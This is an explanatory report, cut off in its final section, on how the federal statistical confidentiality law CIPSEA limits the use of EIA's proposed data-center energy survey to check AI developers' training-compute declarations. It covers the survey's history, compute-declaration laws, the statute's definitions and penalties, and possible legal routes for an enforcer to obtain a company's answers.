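# Statistical confidentiality law and the use of federal energy surveys to check AI compute declarations

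## Background: energy surveys, statistical confidentiality and compute declarations

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the US Department of Energy, collects figures on how the country produces and consumes energy and publishes them, mostly as totals for states, industries or the nation. On 27 November 2026, EIA proposed a new annual survey of data centers, called the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). Data centers are buildings full of servers in which companies store data, run online services and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. EIA intends to protect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Under this federal law, an agency that collects information for statistics generally may not let anyone use it against the company that supplied it.

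Electricity figures for data centers interest people outside energy policy because computation uses electricity. Some governments now attach duties to AI models according to how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). California, for instance, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Such a rule works only if officials know whether a model reaches the threshold, and usually only the developer knows that. This is the reason for compute declarations, in which a developer or operator tells a government what computing hardware it runs or how much computation it used to train a model.

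Suppose that a company declares 8 × 10^25 FLOP for its newest model, a little under a threshold of 10^26, and an official at the agency that enforces the threshold doubts the figure. She cannot inspect the company's training runs. But EIA, part of the same government, holds a form on which the company reported how much electricity its data center used that year. If the run was really twice as large as declared, the site should, other things being equal, have used more electricity. She would like to compare the two figures, but CIPSEA generally prevents her from doing so. The policy dispute is about whether it should, and how much she would learn from the comparison.

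The case is still hypothetical, because EIA does not plan to collect the first answers until 2027 and no federal law in force in early December 2026 appears to require the declaration.

### EIA and the offices around it

The Department of Energy gathers statistics, makes policy and enforces rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), no binding federal energy standard applies specifically to the operation of private data centers. But since 2012 the department has regulated the efficiency of computer room air conditioners, which are common in smaller data centers. It therefore regulates some of the cooling equipment that its statisticians want to ask about. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission and wholesale electricity markets, is an independent commission within the same department.

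The law sets EIA apart from these offices. EIA (2026) states that no other officer or employee of the US government has to approve its data, analysis or forecasts. An energy secretary who disliked a figure for data-center demand could not lawfully withhold it for that reason. This independence protects what EIA publishes, but who may read the individual forms depends on the law behind each collection and on the confidentiality pledge, the promise on a survey form about who may see the answers and for what use. EIA makes that promise form by form, and not every EIA form carries the CIPSEA pledge.

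Until this year EIA had little direct information about data centers, largely because its ten electric power surveys go to entities that, according to EIA (2025), produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity or help keep the power system reliable. A data center mostly buys electricity, so its consumption reaches EIA, if at all, as an indistinguishable part of a utility's sales, for example on Form EIA-861, the annual report in which utilities list their sales and customers.

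National figures therefore rest on estimates. The Congressional Research Service uses one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which put data centers at about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of US electricity consumption, excluding cryptocurrency. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated in 2024 that AI accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of data-center energy. That share has very likely grown since, but inferring AI activity from electricity use can be misleading because much of what data centers do is unrelated to training models.

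### Statistical and nonstatistical purposes

CIPSEA rests on a distinction between statistical and nonstatistical purposes. A statistical purpose means describing, estimating or analysing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. A nonstatistical purpose means using information in identifiable form in a way that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits, including for regulation, law enforcement or adjudication. Information is in identifiable form if someone could reasonably infer from it, directly or indirectly, who the respondent was. Deleting the company's name is often not enough to prevent this. If a county has only one 300-megawatt data center, for example, a reader could identify its operator from a row that omits the name but gives the county and capacity.

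Suppose a site reports using 400,000 megawatt-hours for the year, equivalent to a steady load of about 46 megawatts. An EIA analyst who adds that number to those from every other site to get a national total is using it for a statistical purpose. So is a colleague who works out how cooling energy varies with climate across several hundred sites. When the official in the earlier example uses the same number to judge whether this operator's compute declaration is believable, the purpose is nonstatistical, because she wants to learn about one company and may act on what she learns.

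The information is identical in all three cases, and only the use differs. Even uses meant to help a respondent can be forbidden. A program office that read the forms to pick out efficient operators for a grant would affect the benefits of particular respondents, just as a prosecutor would affect their rights. Removing the punishment doesn't help much either, because a government researcher who grades the accuracy of one named company's declaration is still not describing a group.

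Here, "enforcement agency" means any public body that would use the data to act against a named company. This includes police forces and prosecutors, but also an office that checks AI developers' filings and can fine them.

### From the pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA had tried to survey data centers before. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency approached 50 facilities for a pilot study that it reported on in 2021, and 9 responded. The sample would have been too small to support national statistics even if every facility had responded.

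The second attempt began on 25 March 2026, when EIA announced three voluntary pilot studies. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. EIA planned web questionnaires for Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews for the Virginia and DC area. It asked each company to report on at least one data center in the region. The topics were energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, cooling systems and "server metrics".

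On the same date, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to EIA in support of a mandatory annual survey, which they wanted partly to hold technology companies to promises about utility costs. In the letter, which Warren's office published, they argued that EIA could already compel answers under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets it require energy data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

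Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator, replied by letter on 9 April that EIA would evaluate the first pilots, run a second round with a refined questionnaire in at least three more states, finish both rounds by 30 September, and only then develop the full survey (EIA, 2026). He called the pilots "a necessary step" toward a nationwide mandatory survey, and wrote that "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)" through the usual notice and public comment. The senators' press release, *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), presented this as the first time EIA had announced such plans. That is a fair reading, but Abbey's wording leaves EIA free to change the plan.

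Abbey also said that the pilots covered on-site power generation, each data center's type, age and floor area, and its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. The server questions are the most relevant to checking a compute declaration, since they come closest to covering what hardware is in the building. To limit the burden, however, EIA asked each respondent only some of the questions, depending on the facility's location.

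Abbey wrote that companies' responses were voluntary, as required by the general approval under which EIA runs such tests. He added that the agency could use the data for internal and public research reports and white papers, though the results would not count as official government statistics. EIA did not name a confidentiality pledge in his letter or in the March release, so a company could not have learned from those documents whether CIPSEA covered its pilot answers. The pledge would have to come from the questionnaire or accompanying material.

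EIA formally proposed the survey in a Federal Register notice on 27 November. It would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 megawatt, as the trade outlet Voltgrid News reported in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, about 8.7 hours each. At the notice's hourly rate of $94.94, the survey would cost respondents $1,158,268 a year, or a little over $800 each. EIA plans to run it in 2027, asking about the preceding year, as part of a general shift from consumption surveys every few years to annual ones. Six months earlier, EIA (2026) had published a similar notice for Form EIA-847, an annual survey of manufacturers.

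The survey's one-megawatt threshold is low for AI training. The Congressional Research Service cites an April 2025 estimate that training one large model drew 25.3 megawatts, so the survey would cover sites that host runs of that size.

The unit of reporting may be a bigger obstacle. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra, gives EIA's definition of a facility. The definition covers free-standing buildings and clearly delineated areas that house servers, storage and network equipment, together with their backup power and cooling. It also covers campuses where several buildings share power and cooling. EIA would therefore receive annual figures for each site, while a compute declaration might concern one model trained over a few months at several sites. The respondent and the developer may also be different companies. In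 colocation, a landlord runs the building and rents space in it to others, so the landlord may know how much electricity was used but not what the tenants' machines were computing.

According to Voltgrid News, EIA stated in the notice that it would publish the survey's figures only in aggregate under the "Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018" (CIPSEA). Congress first passed CIPSEA in 2002, and the year 2018 refers to its re-enactment in the Evidence Act, which became law in January 2019. The reference to the statute matters more than the promise about publication, because an agency that published only totals could still pass individual forms to a regulator, and CIPSEA restricts that too.

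EIA did not list the survey questions in the notice. It described the content only as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", so the server questions from the pilots may or may not be included. EIA also did not say whether companies would have to answer, although Abbey had written in April of a mandatory survey. It will have to specify this before it sends out the form, because federal paperwork rules require agencies to tell respondents whether a response is mandatory or voluntary.

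Those rules come from the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. Before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, it needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a step called paperwork clearance here. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in a report updated in May, says the process takes months. EIA is at the beginning of that process. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and OMB has not yet approved the form.

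On 1 December Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which, 商傳媒 reports, requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861 to cover computing loads. The president signed the act two days later, as the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Utilities fill out Form EIA-861, so EIA will get information about data centers from the companies that sell them power and, if OMB approves Form EIA-872, from the data centers themselves.

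### Compute declarations in law

The US government once came close to creating a standing system of compute declarations. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to obtain reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models and from those holding large computing clusters. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, covering both the computation companies used and the hardware they had. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough network links between its machines.

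President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and none appears to have followed. Developers therefore have no general federal duty to tell the government how much computation a model took. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish certain safety information and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that complies reveals, in effect, that it has exceeded that threshold, but the act does not require it to report how many operations it used.

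The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires a company to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, and to keep technical documentation of the computation used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. European officials can request that documentation and compare the two figures without involving a statistical agency, although both figures come from the company whose declaration is in doubt.

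Several bills in Congress would have companies report their energy use but not their computation. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 would let EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency collect data on the annual electricity consumption of data centers and cryptocurrency mines. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in late October 2026, would have EIA collect and publish each data center's ownership and its energy and water use. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading information could be fined up to $1 million a day (Edwards 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). The bill would therefore have EIA publish facts about individual operators, nearly the opposite of what EIA has proposed for Form EIA-872.

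The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes nearer to a duty to declare compute. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give an office in the Department of Energy information on request, including details of how they trained the model. If the bill passed and EIA went ahead with its survey, the department would hold both the training details and the survey answers on electricity, but CIPSEA would restrict what EIA could share with the other office.

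## What the confidentiality statute forbids

The president signed CIPSEA on 17 December 2002 as part of a law on electronic government. In a seminar talk two months later, Kirkendall (2003), who directed EIA's statistics and methods group, explained that before CIPSEA most agencies had no specific law that kept answers to their surveys confidential. She expected the new protection to encourage companies to respond and to spare agencies disputes over which records they had to release.

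The rules are now in title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents* (2023), beginning at section 3561. The Code also includes a finding by Congress that a confidentiality pledge assures respondents that their information "will not be used against such individuals or organizations in any agency action". The finding isn't binding, but the surrounding sections contain binding rules, which depend on a few defined terms.

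### What the defined terms cover

Under the statute, any use of identifiable data that is not statistical counts as nonstatistical, and regulation, law enforcement and adjudication are only examples. An official therefore can't get around the law by inventing a purpose that seems to fit neither category, such as "risk screening".

The statute also counts releasing protected answers under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, as a nonstatistical purpose. A journalist or competitor who requested a company's Form EIA-872 would not receive it.

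Statistical purposes include totals and averages, and the methods and procedures that support them. EIA staff may use one company's form to correct the survey's mailing list, find out whether a question confused people, or query a number that looks wrong.

"Respondent" also has a broader meaning than in everyday usage. It includes both whoever fills in the form and whoever the requested information is about. If EIA asked a colocation landlord how much power its largest tenant drew, the tenant would probably count as a respondent, even if it had never seen the form.

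A published total can also reveal a respondent's data. Kirkendall illustrated this with EIA's figures for coal stocks at industrial plants at the end of September 2002. EIA published 296,000 short tons for New York and 202,000 for Pennsylvania, but withheld New Jersey's figure to avoid revealing data on individual companies. It also withheld the total for the three states, because a reader could have subtracted the other two figures from it to get New Jersey's.

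Statisticians use simple rules to decide which totals to withhold. One that Kirkendall recommended is the p-percent rule. Under this rule, an agency withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds T when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

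Suppose a county has only three data centers, whose operators report 400,000, 90,000 and 10,000 megawatt-hours. The operator of the second site could subtract its own figure from the published total of 500,000 and conclude that the largest site used at most 410,000, which is only 2.5 percent too high. With p set at 10, the left side of the formula is 10,000 and the right side is 40,000, so the agency would withhold the total.

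Most counties have few large data centers, and the sites vary greatly in size. EIA will therefore probably have to withhold many of the new survey's local figures, so an enforcement agency would often be unable to use them to work out what individual sites reported.

### Use, disclosure and consent

Section 3572 restricts both how EIA uses the forms and whom it shows them to. Officers, employees and agents must use the answers "exclusively for statistical purposes" and protect them in line with the pledge. EIA therefore could not use the answers for enforcement itself, even if it never shared them outside the agency.

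EIA may disclose identifiable answers for a nonstatistical use only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law prohibits the disclosure.

The act does not define informed consent. It also leaves some doubt about whether EIA's administrator or the energy secretary must approve a disclosure as head of the agency, because its definition of "agency" is broad enough to fit either EIA or the whole Department of Energy. In colocation, the landlord and the tenant may both be respondents, and it is unclear whether one company's consent would be enough, so a cautious EIA would ask both for consent.

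If the broad definition of "agency" covers the whole department, then EIA arguably discloses nothing when it passes a form to another office in the same department. The rule on use would still limit the department's officers to statistics, whoever holds the form.

Other parts of the act apply to officials above EIA. Section 3563 requires statistical agencies to protect respondents' trust by ensuring that their answers stay confidential and are used only for statistical purposes. The head of every agency, including the energy secretary, must "enable, support, and facilitate" this work.

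The White House budget office (OMB) oversees confidentiality policy under CIPSEA and has a separate power to direct agencies to share information. CIPSEA preserves that power only for disclosures consistent with other applicable law, so OMB could not order EIA to give the forms to an enforcement agency either.

### Who may see the forms, and the criminal penalty

EIA can appoint outsiders as agents, who work with confidential answers under the same restrictions as its own staff. An agent may be a university researcher, a consultant, an employee of a private company or another government body, or a contractor who designs or maintains the computer systems. Every agent must agree in writing to obey the laws that protect the information.

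Most of the people with access work for contractors. EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) reports that 574 people completed the agency's confidentiality training in 2018. Of these, 128 were federal employees and 446 were contractors' employees whom EIA had designated as agents. Among the agents, 195 collected or managed data, 112 processed or analysed data or planned surveys, and 139 provided computer support.

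Outside researchers apply through a portal that federal statistical agencies share. They have to show why public information cannot answer their question and name any other data they want to link to EIA's. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2026) lists the steps after EIA approves a project. The researcher's employer signs a data access agreement. The researcher completes CIPSEA training and signs a nondisclosure agreement, in which they also affirm that they are a US citizen. They then work with the data at EIA's headquarters in Washington. EIA expects about 20 such researchers a year.

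Access of this kind is meant for people who are building "evidence", which in CIPSEA means information from statistical activities carried out for a statistical purpose, rather than evidence for a prosecution. An official from an enforcement agency could in principle become an agent, because people who work for other government bodies are eligible. But she could use the forms only for statistical work, and she could not take what she learned about a company back to her own agency.

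Agents and employees face the same criminal penalty. It applies to someone who has sworn to observe the law, obtained the information through the job, and willfully disclosed it to "a person or agency not entitled to receive it", knowing that CIPSEA prohibited the disclosure. The offence is a class E felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. An employee who leaked a company's form to a regulator would therefore commit the same crime as one who leaked it to a newspaper.

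The felony penalty doesn't cover every breach. It doesn't reach an analyst who misuses a company's answers without telling anyone, though that breaks the rule on use, or someone who sends a file to the wrong address by mistake. The penalty is aimed at the people who hold the data, so an official in another department who received a leaked form would not face it merely for reading it, though other laws might apply. Section 3572 doesn't give the company a right to sue, and it contains no instruction to courts about what to do with survey answers that reach a prosecutor unlawfully.

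### The clause on EIA's data

Several energy laws from the 1970s require EIA to share information, but section 3564(d) prevents them from overriding confidentiality. That section grew out of a dispute in the early 1990s over the Justice Department's access to EIA data.

The clause applies only if EIA acquired the data under a pledge of confidentiality and designated them for exclusively statistical use. When it applies, nobody can use the listed energy laws to obtain the data in identifiable form for a nonstatistical purpose. Otherwise, those older laws apply as written.

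One of the listed laws is the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974. Congress wrote section 11 of the act (*15 USC 796*) to give the government, the states and the public reliable energy information. The act defines that information to include energy consumption "wherever carried on", as well as costs, capital investment and corporate structure.

Under this section, a company can ask the government to keep trade secrets and other proprietary information from the public, but not from certain public bodies. The Attorney General, the Interior Secretary, the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission can obtain the information on request when they need it for their duties under "this and other statutes". Congress can also obtain it, as can a congressional committee whose chairman asks for it. The Department of Energy repeats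 this list in its own rule, *Confidentiality of energy information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations.

The words "and other statutes" allow the Attorney General to seek a company's figures for reasons unrelated to energy, which makes this a powerful route for an enforcement agency. A prosecutor who suspected a false compute declaration could argue that she needed the company's electricity figures for a fraud case.

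EIA understands the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 to require the agency to give company-specific data to any other federal agency that requests them for official use. That would include agencies created after the act, such as a new office for AI oversight. The sections of the act that Congress listed in the clause also deal with access for congressional committees, government auditors and the states.

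The remaining law is the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977, which created the department and EIA. Section 205 lets other offices in the department obtain information from EIA that relates to their work. Section 407 gives similar access to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which took over many of the Federal Power Commission's functions.

Without section 3564(d), an official who wanted one operator's electricity figures would have several ways to get them. Kirkendall said in 2003 that CIPSEA overrode the laws that had required EIA to share data for official purposes. Once EIA put a survey in the new category, she said, it could no longer share the answers for nonstatistical purposes with the Energy Department's policy staff, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency or the Justice Department.

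Both conditions depend on decisions that EIA makes before it receives any answers. EIA has announced that it intends to rely on CIPSEA for Form EIA-872, but it has not yet issued the form. If it dropped the pledge from the final version, the older laws would apply to the answers. Once companies answer under the pledge, though, EIA can't remove the protection from those answers, even if it changes its policy for the next year's survey.

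The legal protection for this year's pilot studies is less certain, because EIA (2026) named no pledge in its April letter about them. If the questionnaires carried the CIPSEA pledge, section 3564(d) protects the answers. If they did not, an enforcement agency could try to obtain the answers under the older laws without waiting for the national survey.

### EIA's two confidentiality statements

A company can tell which regime applies from the confidentiality statement on its form. EIA uses two main versions for information it keeps from the public. The table compares the CIPSEA pledge, as EIA worded it in 2018, with the weaker statement it uses on other forms.

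| Subject | CIPSEA pledge | Weaker statement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "statistical purposes only" | Nonstatistical purposes too, including administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and adjudicatory ones |
| Secrecy | "confidential by law" | EIA withholds the information from the public to the extent that FOIA exemptions and trade-secret law allow |
| Other agencies | No disclosure in identifiable form "without your consent" | EIA provides company-specific data to other federal agencies that request them for official use |
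| Penalty for staff | Jail, a fine or both for anyone who "willfully discloses" identifiable answers | None mentioned |

The word "confidential" can therefore mislead. Under the weaker statement, EIA may keep a company's figures from competitors and reporters but give them to a prosecutor. A respondent who stopped reading at the promise to withhold information from the public would miss this.

In 2018 the CIPSEA pledge covered eleven EIA surveys:

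- **Petroleum sales and prices:** the petroleum product sales identification survey (EIA-863, then suspended), the gasoline price survey (EIA-878) and the diesel price survey (EIA-888).
- **Oil and natural gas:** the natural gas marketers survey (EIA-910), the weekly underground gas storage report (EIA-912) and the monthly oil and gas production report (EIA-914).
- **Uranium:** the quarterly and annual production reports (EIA-851Q and EIA-851A) and the annual marketing survey (EIA-858).
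- **Buildings:** the surveys of energy use in commercial buildings (EIA-871) and in homes (EIA-457).

The weaker statement appears on forms such as the monthly refinery report (EIA-810). It also covers the fuel costs that some power plants report on Form EIA-923. EIA treats other information as public from the start. For example, it publishes each utility's answers to Form EIA-861.

In 2003 Kirkendall listed surveys of energy users among the likely candidates for CIPSEA protection. The commercial buildings survey already has it, and Voltgrid News reports that EIA plans to run the data-center survey, Form EIA-872, as the annual part of its commercial energy statistics. EIA is therefore proposing to treat data centers as it treats other commercial buildings, and there is no sign that it wrote special protection for AI companies.

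EIA has had to weaken the pledge once, because of cybersecurity screening rather than enforcement. It used to promise that only its own staff and sworn agents would see the answers. In December 2015, Congress passed the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security screens the internet traffic of civilian agencies. The department's system, Einstein 3A, searches the traffic for signatures of malicious software and moves suspicious packets to a secure area, where the department's staff can inspect them.

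EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) removed the agency's promise that nobody else would see a survey response and added a sentence about cybersecurity screening. EIA could no longer make that promise because a screened packet might contain part of a response. The change took effect on 12 January 2017, the day EIA published it.

EIA argued that the screening in effect gave respondents stronger protection, because the government could use it only to guard information and systems against cyber threats. That is reasonable as far as hackers are concerned, but the screening is still an exception to the old promise about who would see the answers, though it doesn't let a regulator use them. Congress created that exception. When it re-enacted CIPSEA in 2019, it provided that inconsistent laws passed after 17 December 2002 would prevail. Congress could open future survey answers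 to enforcement agencies in the same way, by passing a law that clearly did so.

EIA also changed the pledge's warning about jail between the 2017 notice and the 2018 surveys. The 2017 pledge said, in effect, that staff could go to jail for making identifiable information public. By 2018 the warning applied to anyone who willfully disclosed it, which is closer to the statute's wording. An employee who quietly emailed a form to a regulator would certainly have disclosed it, even though the form would not be public in the ordinary sense.

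### A request for one operator's answers

Suppose EIA runs the survey in 2027 with the CIPSEA pledge. The enforcement official who doubts a declaration of 8 × 10^25 FLOP asks EIA for the operator's answers for the previous year so that she can compare the site's electricity use with the declaration. She promises to keep the form secret.

CIPSEA covers the form because EIA collected the answers under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The protection would apply even if the survey were mandatory, because the definition of a respondent includes organisations that the government requires to answer.

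The answers are also in identifiable form. Because the official has named the operator, she would know whose answers they were even if the name were deleted from her copy. Asking EIA only for a yes or no on whether the electricity figure fits the declaration would not avoid the problem, because the reply would still give her information about a company whose identity she knew.

Her purpose is nonstatistical because she wants to assess one company's compliance with a rule. That remains true if she uses the answers only to decide whether to open an investigation and gathers her own evidence later, because choosing whom to investigate is part of law enforcement. She also can't rely on her promise of secrecy, because CIPSEA restricts how she may use the answers as well as who may see them.

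She could still ask the operator to consent to disclosure. If it agreed, the head of the agency would have to approve the disclosure and confirm that no other law prohibited it. But a company that had understated its computation would have good reason to refuse, and an honest company could give her its electricity bills directly, which would be quicker.

Section 3564(d) prevents the official from using the energy laws of the 1970s to make EIA share the answers for official use, because the answers meet both of the section's conditions. CIPSEA has exceptions for prosecuting companies that give false answers to EIA and for statistical requests from Congress, but neither covers a request to check a declaration that a company made to someone else.

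EIA would have to refuse the official's request, and a subpoena would probably fail too. EIA maintains that CIPSEA and similar laws "immunize" survey answers from legal process. Section 3572 doesn't use that word, so EIA's position depends on the general ban on disclosure, but that ban has no exception for subpoenas.

Even if the energy secretary took up the official's case, the secretary could not order EIA to release the form. Nor could the secretary read it privately and then call the enforcement agency, since that would also be a nonstatistical use. The secretary could ask the operator for consent or propose a different survey.

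The hardest position may be that of an EIA analyst who happens to notice the discrepancy. She might be reviewing the operator's form when she remembers a news report about its declaration and sees that the site's electricity use looks far too high for the declared computation. She may investigate whether the survey answer is wrong, because accurate answers serve a statistical purpose. She can call the company, ask it to check the figure and correct the form if necessary.

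In some cases, section 11 of the 1974 supply act lets EIA officials enter business premises at reasonable times and examine records to verify energy information that the government has collected. If they inspected a site for a CIPSEA survey, they could use what they found only to improve the statistics.

The law bars the analyst from alerting the enforcement agency, even if she does not send it the form. A remark such as "you should take another look at that company" could reveal what the company had reported, and if she made it knowing it was prohibited, she could face the felony charge.

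Whistleblower law makes her position somewhat less clear. A clause in EIA's contracts preserves employees' existing rights to report violations of law to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct in a department. The clause creates no new right to disclose survey answers, and it probably would not protect someone who used them to report a private company's false declaration to another agency.

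The analyst's options therefore depend on which of the company's two statements is false. If the company lied to EIA, EIA may be able to refer the survey answer for prosecution under the false-answer exception. If it told EIA the truth and lied in its compute declaration, she has found the evidence the enforcement official is looking for, but CIPSEA prevents her from passing it on.

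## Lawful ways survey information could still reach an enforcer

CIPSEA keeps the form from the enforcement official, but it allows disclosure with consent and has a few other exceptions. It also governs only what the government does with the answers it collected, so it doesn't make a site's electricity use a secret. This section labels each of seven possible routes "open" if the official could use it through ordinary legal procedures, "narrow" if it works only in special circumstances or gives her little information, and "closed" if the law blocks it.

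### Consent: narrow

The wording of a survey's confidentiality pledge partly determines how easily EIA could ask a company to consent to disclosure. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Implementation Guidance for Title V of the E-Government Act* (2007), agencies should include the phrase "without your consent" in a pledge only if they can reasonably expect to ask for consent, but leaving it out could cause difficulties if an agency wants to ask later. In 2018, EIA included the phrase in the written pledge for nine surveys but not in the shorter version for two weekly telephone surveys. It has not yet published the pledge for Form EIA-872.

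An honest company might welcome the request. It answered the survey before anyone questioned its declaration, so the figure in EIA's files is more convincing than one it compiles afterwards. But the official would learn little from a refusal, because honest companies also have reasons to keep their electricity use from competitors.

The government could try to make consent a condition of something the company wants. For example, Congress might require a license for training runs above 10^26 FLOP and make every applicant sign a release covering its survey answers. Mortgage lenders commonly do something similar when they have applicants sign a form that lets the lender get a transcript of their tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service.

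A company could object that such consent isn't real, because a developer that must either sign or stop training has little choice. CIPSEA requires informed consent but doesn't define it. A National Academies Press chapter on how statistical agencies deal with the people they survey discusses informed consent alongside notification, in which an agency tells people what it will do. A signature the company can't withhold looks more like notification. Courts might still accept it, since businesses agree to many conditions in return for licenses, but the question appears unsettled.

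Even a valid signature would not oblige EIA to release anything, because the head of the agency would also have to approve the disclosure. The law also requires EIA to protect respondents' trust, and the Office of Management and Budget has since issued a rule on how agencies should do so. An administrator who thought routine releases would damage the survey could cite this duty as a reason to refuse. To make the license condition work reliably, Congress would have to address EIA's approval as well as the company's.

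In a voluntary accord, companies could promise the government that they would consent to the release of their survey responses if asked. This avoids most of the objection that consent would be coerced, because a company can decline to join. But a promise to consent later is not consent, and a company could break it when the official needed the form. A signed release naming the survey year, the site and the receiving agency would be more useful. At a colocation site, the developer could sign only for itself, and the landlord that filled in the form might refuse to sign.

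EIA also can't make survey answers available to an enforcer by printing a general consent on Form EIA-872. Under OMB's 2007 guidance, an agency may not use CIPSEA to protect information that it collects for any nonstatistical purpose. If a law requires officials to report something such as child abuse, an agency may still run a survey under CIPSEA as long as it describes the reporting in advance and the respondent gives informed consent. Congress could perhaps write a similar reporting duty for data centers, but OMB had in mind facts that an interviewer comes across while doing other work. A question that EIA asked because an enforcement agency wanted the answer would belong on a separate form.

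### False statements: open for lies to EIA, closed for lies in a declaration

Section 3564(g) lets EIA give confidential answers to a law enforcement agency to prosecute a respondent for lying to EIA. The U.S. Code ties this exception tightly to the survey. Only the "collecting agency" may provide the information, and the prosecution must concern false submissions "to the collecting agency" under a law that punishes people for supplying false statistical information. The Code's example is section 221 of title 13, which deals with answers to the census.

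Suppose a site used 400,000 megawatt-hours in a year. The company's report of this to EIA may be true or false, and so may its compute declaration.

| Answer to EIA | Compute declaration | May EIA give the answer to a prosecutor? |
|---|---|---|
| True (400,000) | True | No |
| True (400,000) | False | No |
| False (200,000) | True | Yes, to prosecute the false survey answer |
| False (200,000) | False | Yes, but only to prosecute the false survey answer |

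The official suspects that a company told EIA the truth but understated its computation in its declaration. The exception doesn't apply in that case, even though the declaration went to another part of the same government.

Section 1001 of title 18, the general federal law against false statements, can apply both to a knowingly false declaration to a federal agency and to a false survey answer. A prosecutor could bring both charges, but she could get EIA's records under section 3564(g) only for the charge about the survey.

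An enforcement agency might try to use the exception to get survey information by sending EIA a company's declaration and suggesting that the company's survey answer must be wrong. If EIA checks and finds that the company used 400,000 megawatt-hours but reported 200,000, it may refer the case. If the answer is accurate, EIA has nothing to refer and must keep what it knows confidential.

A company that lies to EIA to make its electricity use match a false declaration risks a prosecution it would avoid by lying only in the declaration. That prosecution could also make the electricity figures public, because trials are normally open and section 3564(g) has no rules on how survey answers are handled at trial. Unless the judge sealed the figures, the official could read them in an indictment or an exhibit like anyone else.

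She couldn't count on this, however. EIA "may" provide the answers, so it can decide not to. Prosecutors would also need evidence that the company knowingly gave false answers, not just that it carelessly misread a meter or misunderstood a question.

### Congress: narrow

Section 3564(i) preserves Congress's power to obtain data "for a statistical purpose", which includes overseeing an agency's statistical work. The clause covers committees, individual members and Congress's agents. A committee that doubted EIA's national total for data centers could therefore ask for the individual survey responses and have its staff add them up again. It could also ask how electricity use varied with site size.

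A committee would have a nonstatistical purpose if it wanted one operator's answers to prepare for questioning the operator's chief executive or to forward to an enforcement agency. Statistical and nonstatistical purposes can mix, as they did in the March letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, which raised concerns about companies' promises on utility costs. EIA's totals could help the senators judge the industry as a whole, but a request for one company's answers to check whether it had kept its promise would fall outside the clause.

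The World Privacy Forum (2006), a privacy research group, said in comments on OMB's draft guidance that disclosing CIPSEA records to Congress was inappropriate. That position is stricter than the statute, which allows statistical requests.

The rules are less clear once Congress has lawfully received the answers. The felony penalty would not apply to a senator, who is neither an employee nor an agent of EIA. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. A senator who obtained the forms to check EIA's arithmetic could probably read one company's figure on the floor without facing criminal charges, and the official could then find it in the Congressional Record. EIA would therefore have good reason to offer the committee tables instead, or to have committee staff review the forms at EIA's offices.

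A committee might also issue a subpoena for openly nonstatistical reasons and argue that a confidentiality statute can't limit its constitutional power to investigate. EIA would answer that Congress itself wrote the limit into section 3564(i). Such disputes usually end in negotiation, so it is hard to say who would win. Even if the committee won, it couldn't impose a penalty for a false compute declaration. The official also couldn't rely on a committee being willing to fight for the forms.

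### Subpoenas, court orders and freedom-of-information requests: closed

FOIA is the least promising of these routes. One federal agency can't use it to request records from another. A state agency can, so California officials checking a developer under state law could file a request, but EIA would have to refuse it. FOIA exempts records that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and the Office of Management and Budget classes CIPSEA as such a statute. EIA would not have to show that releasing the records would harm the company, though it might have to under an exemption for business secrets.

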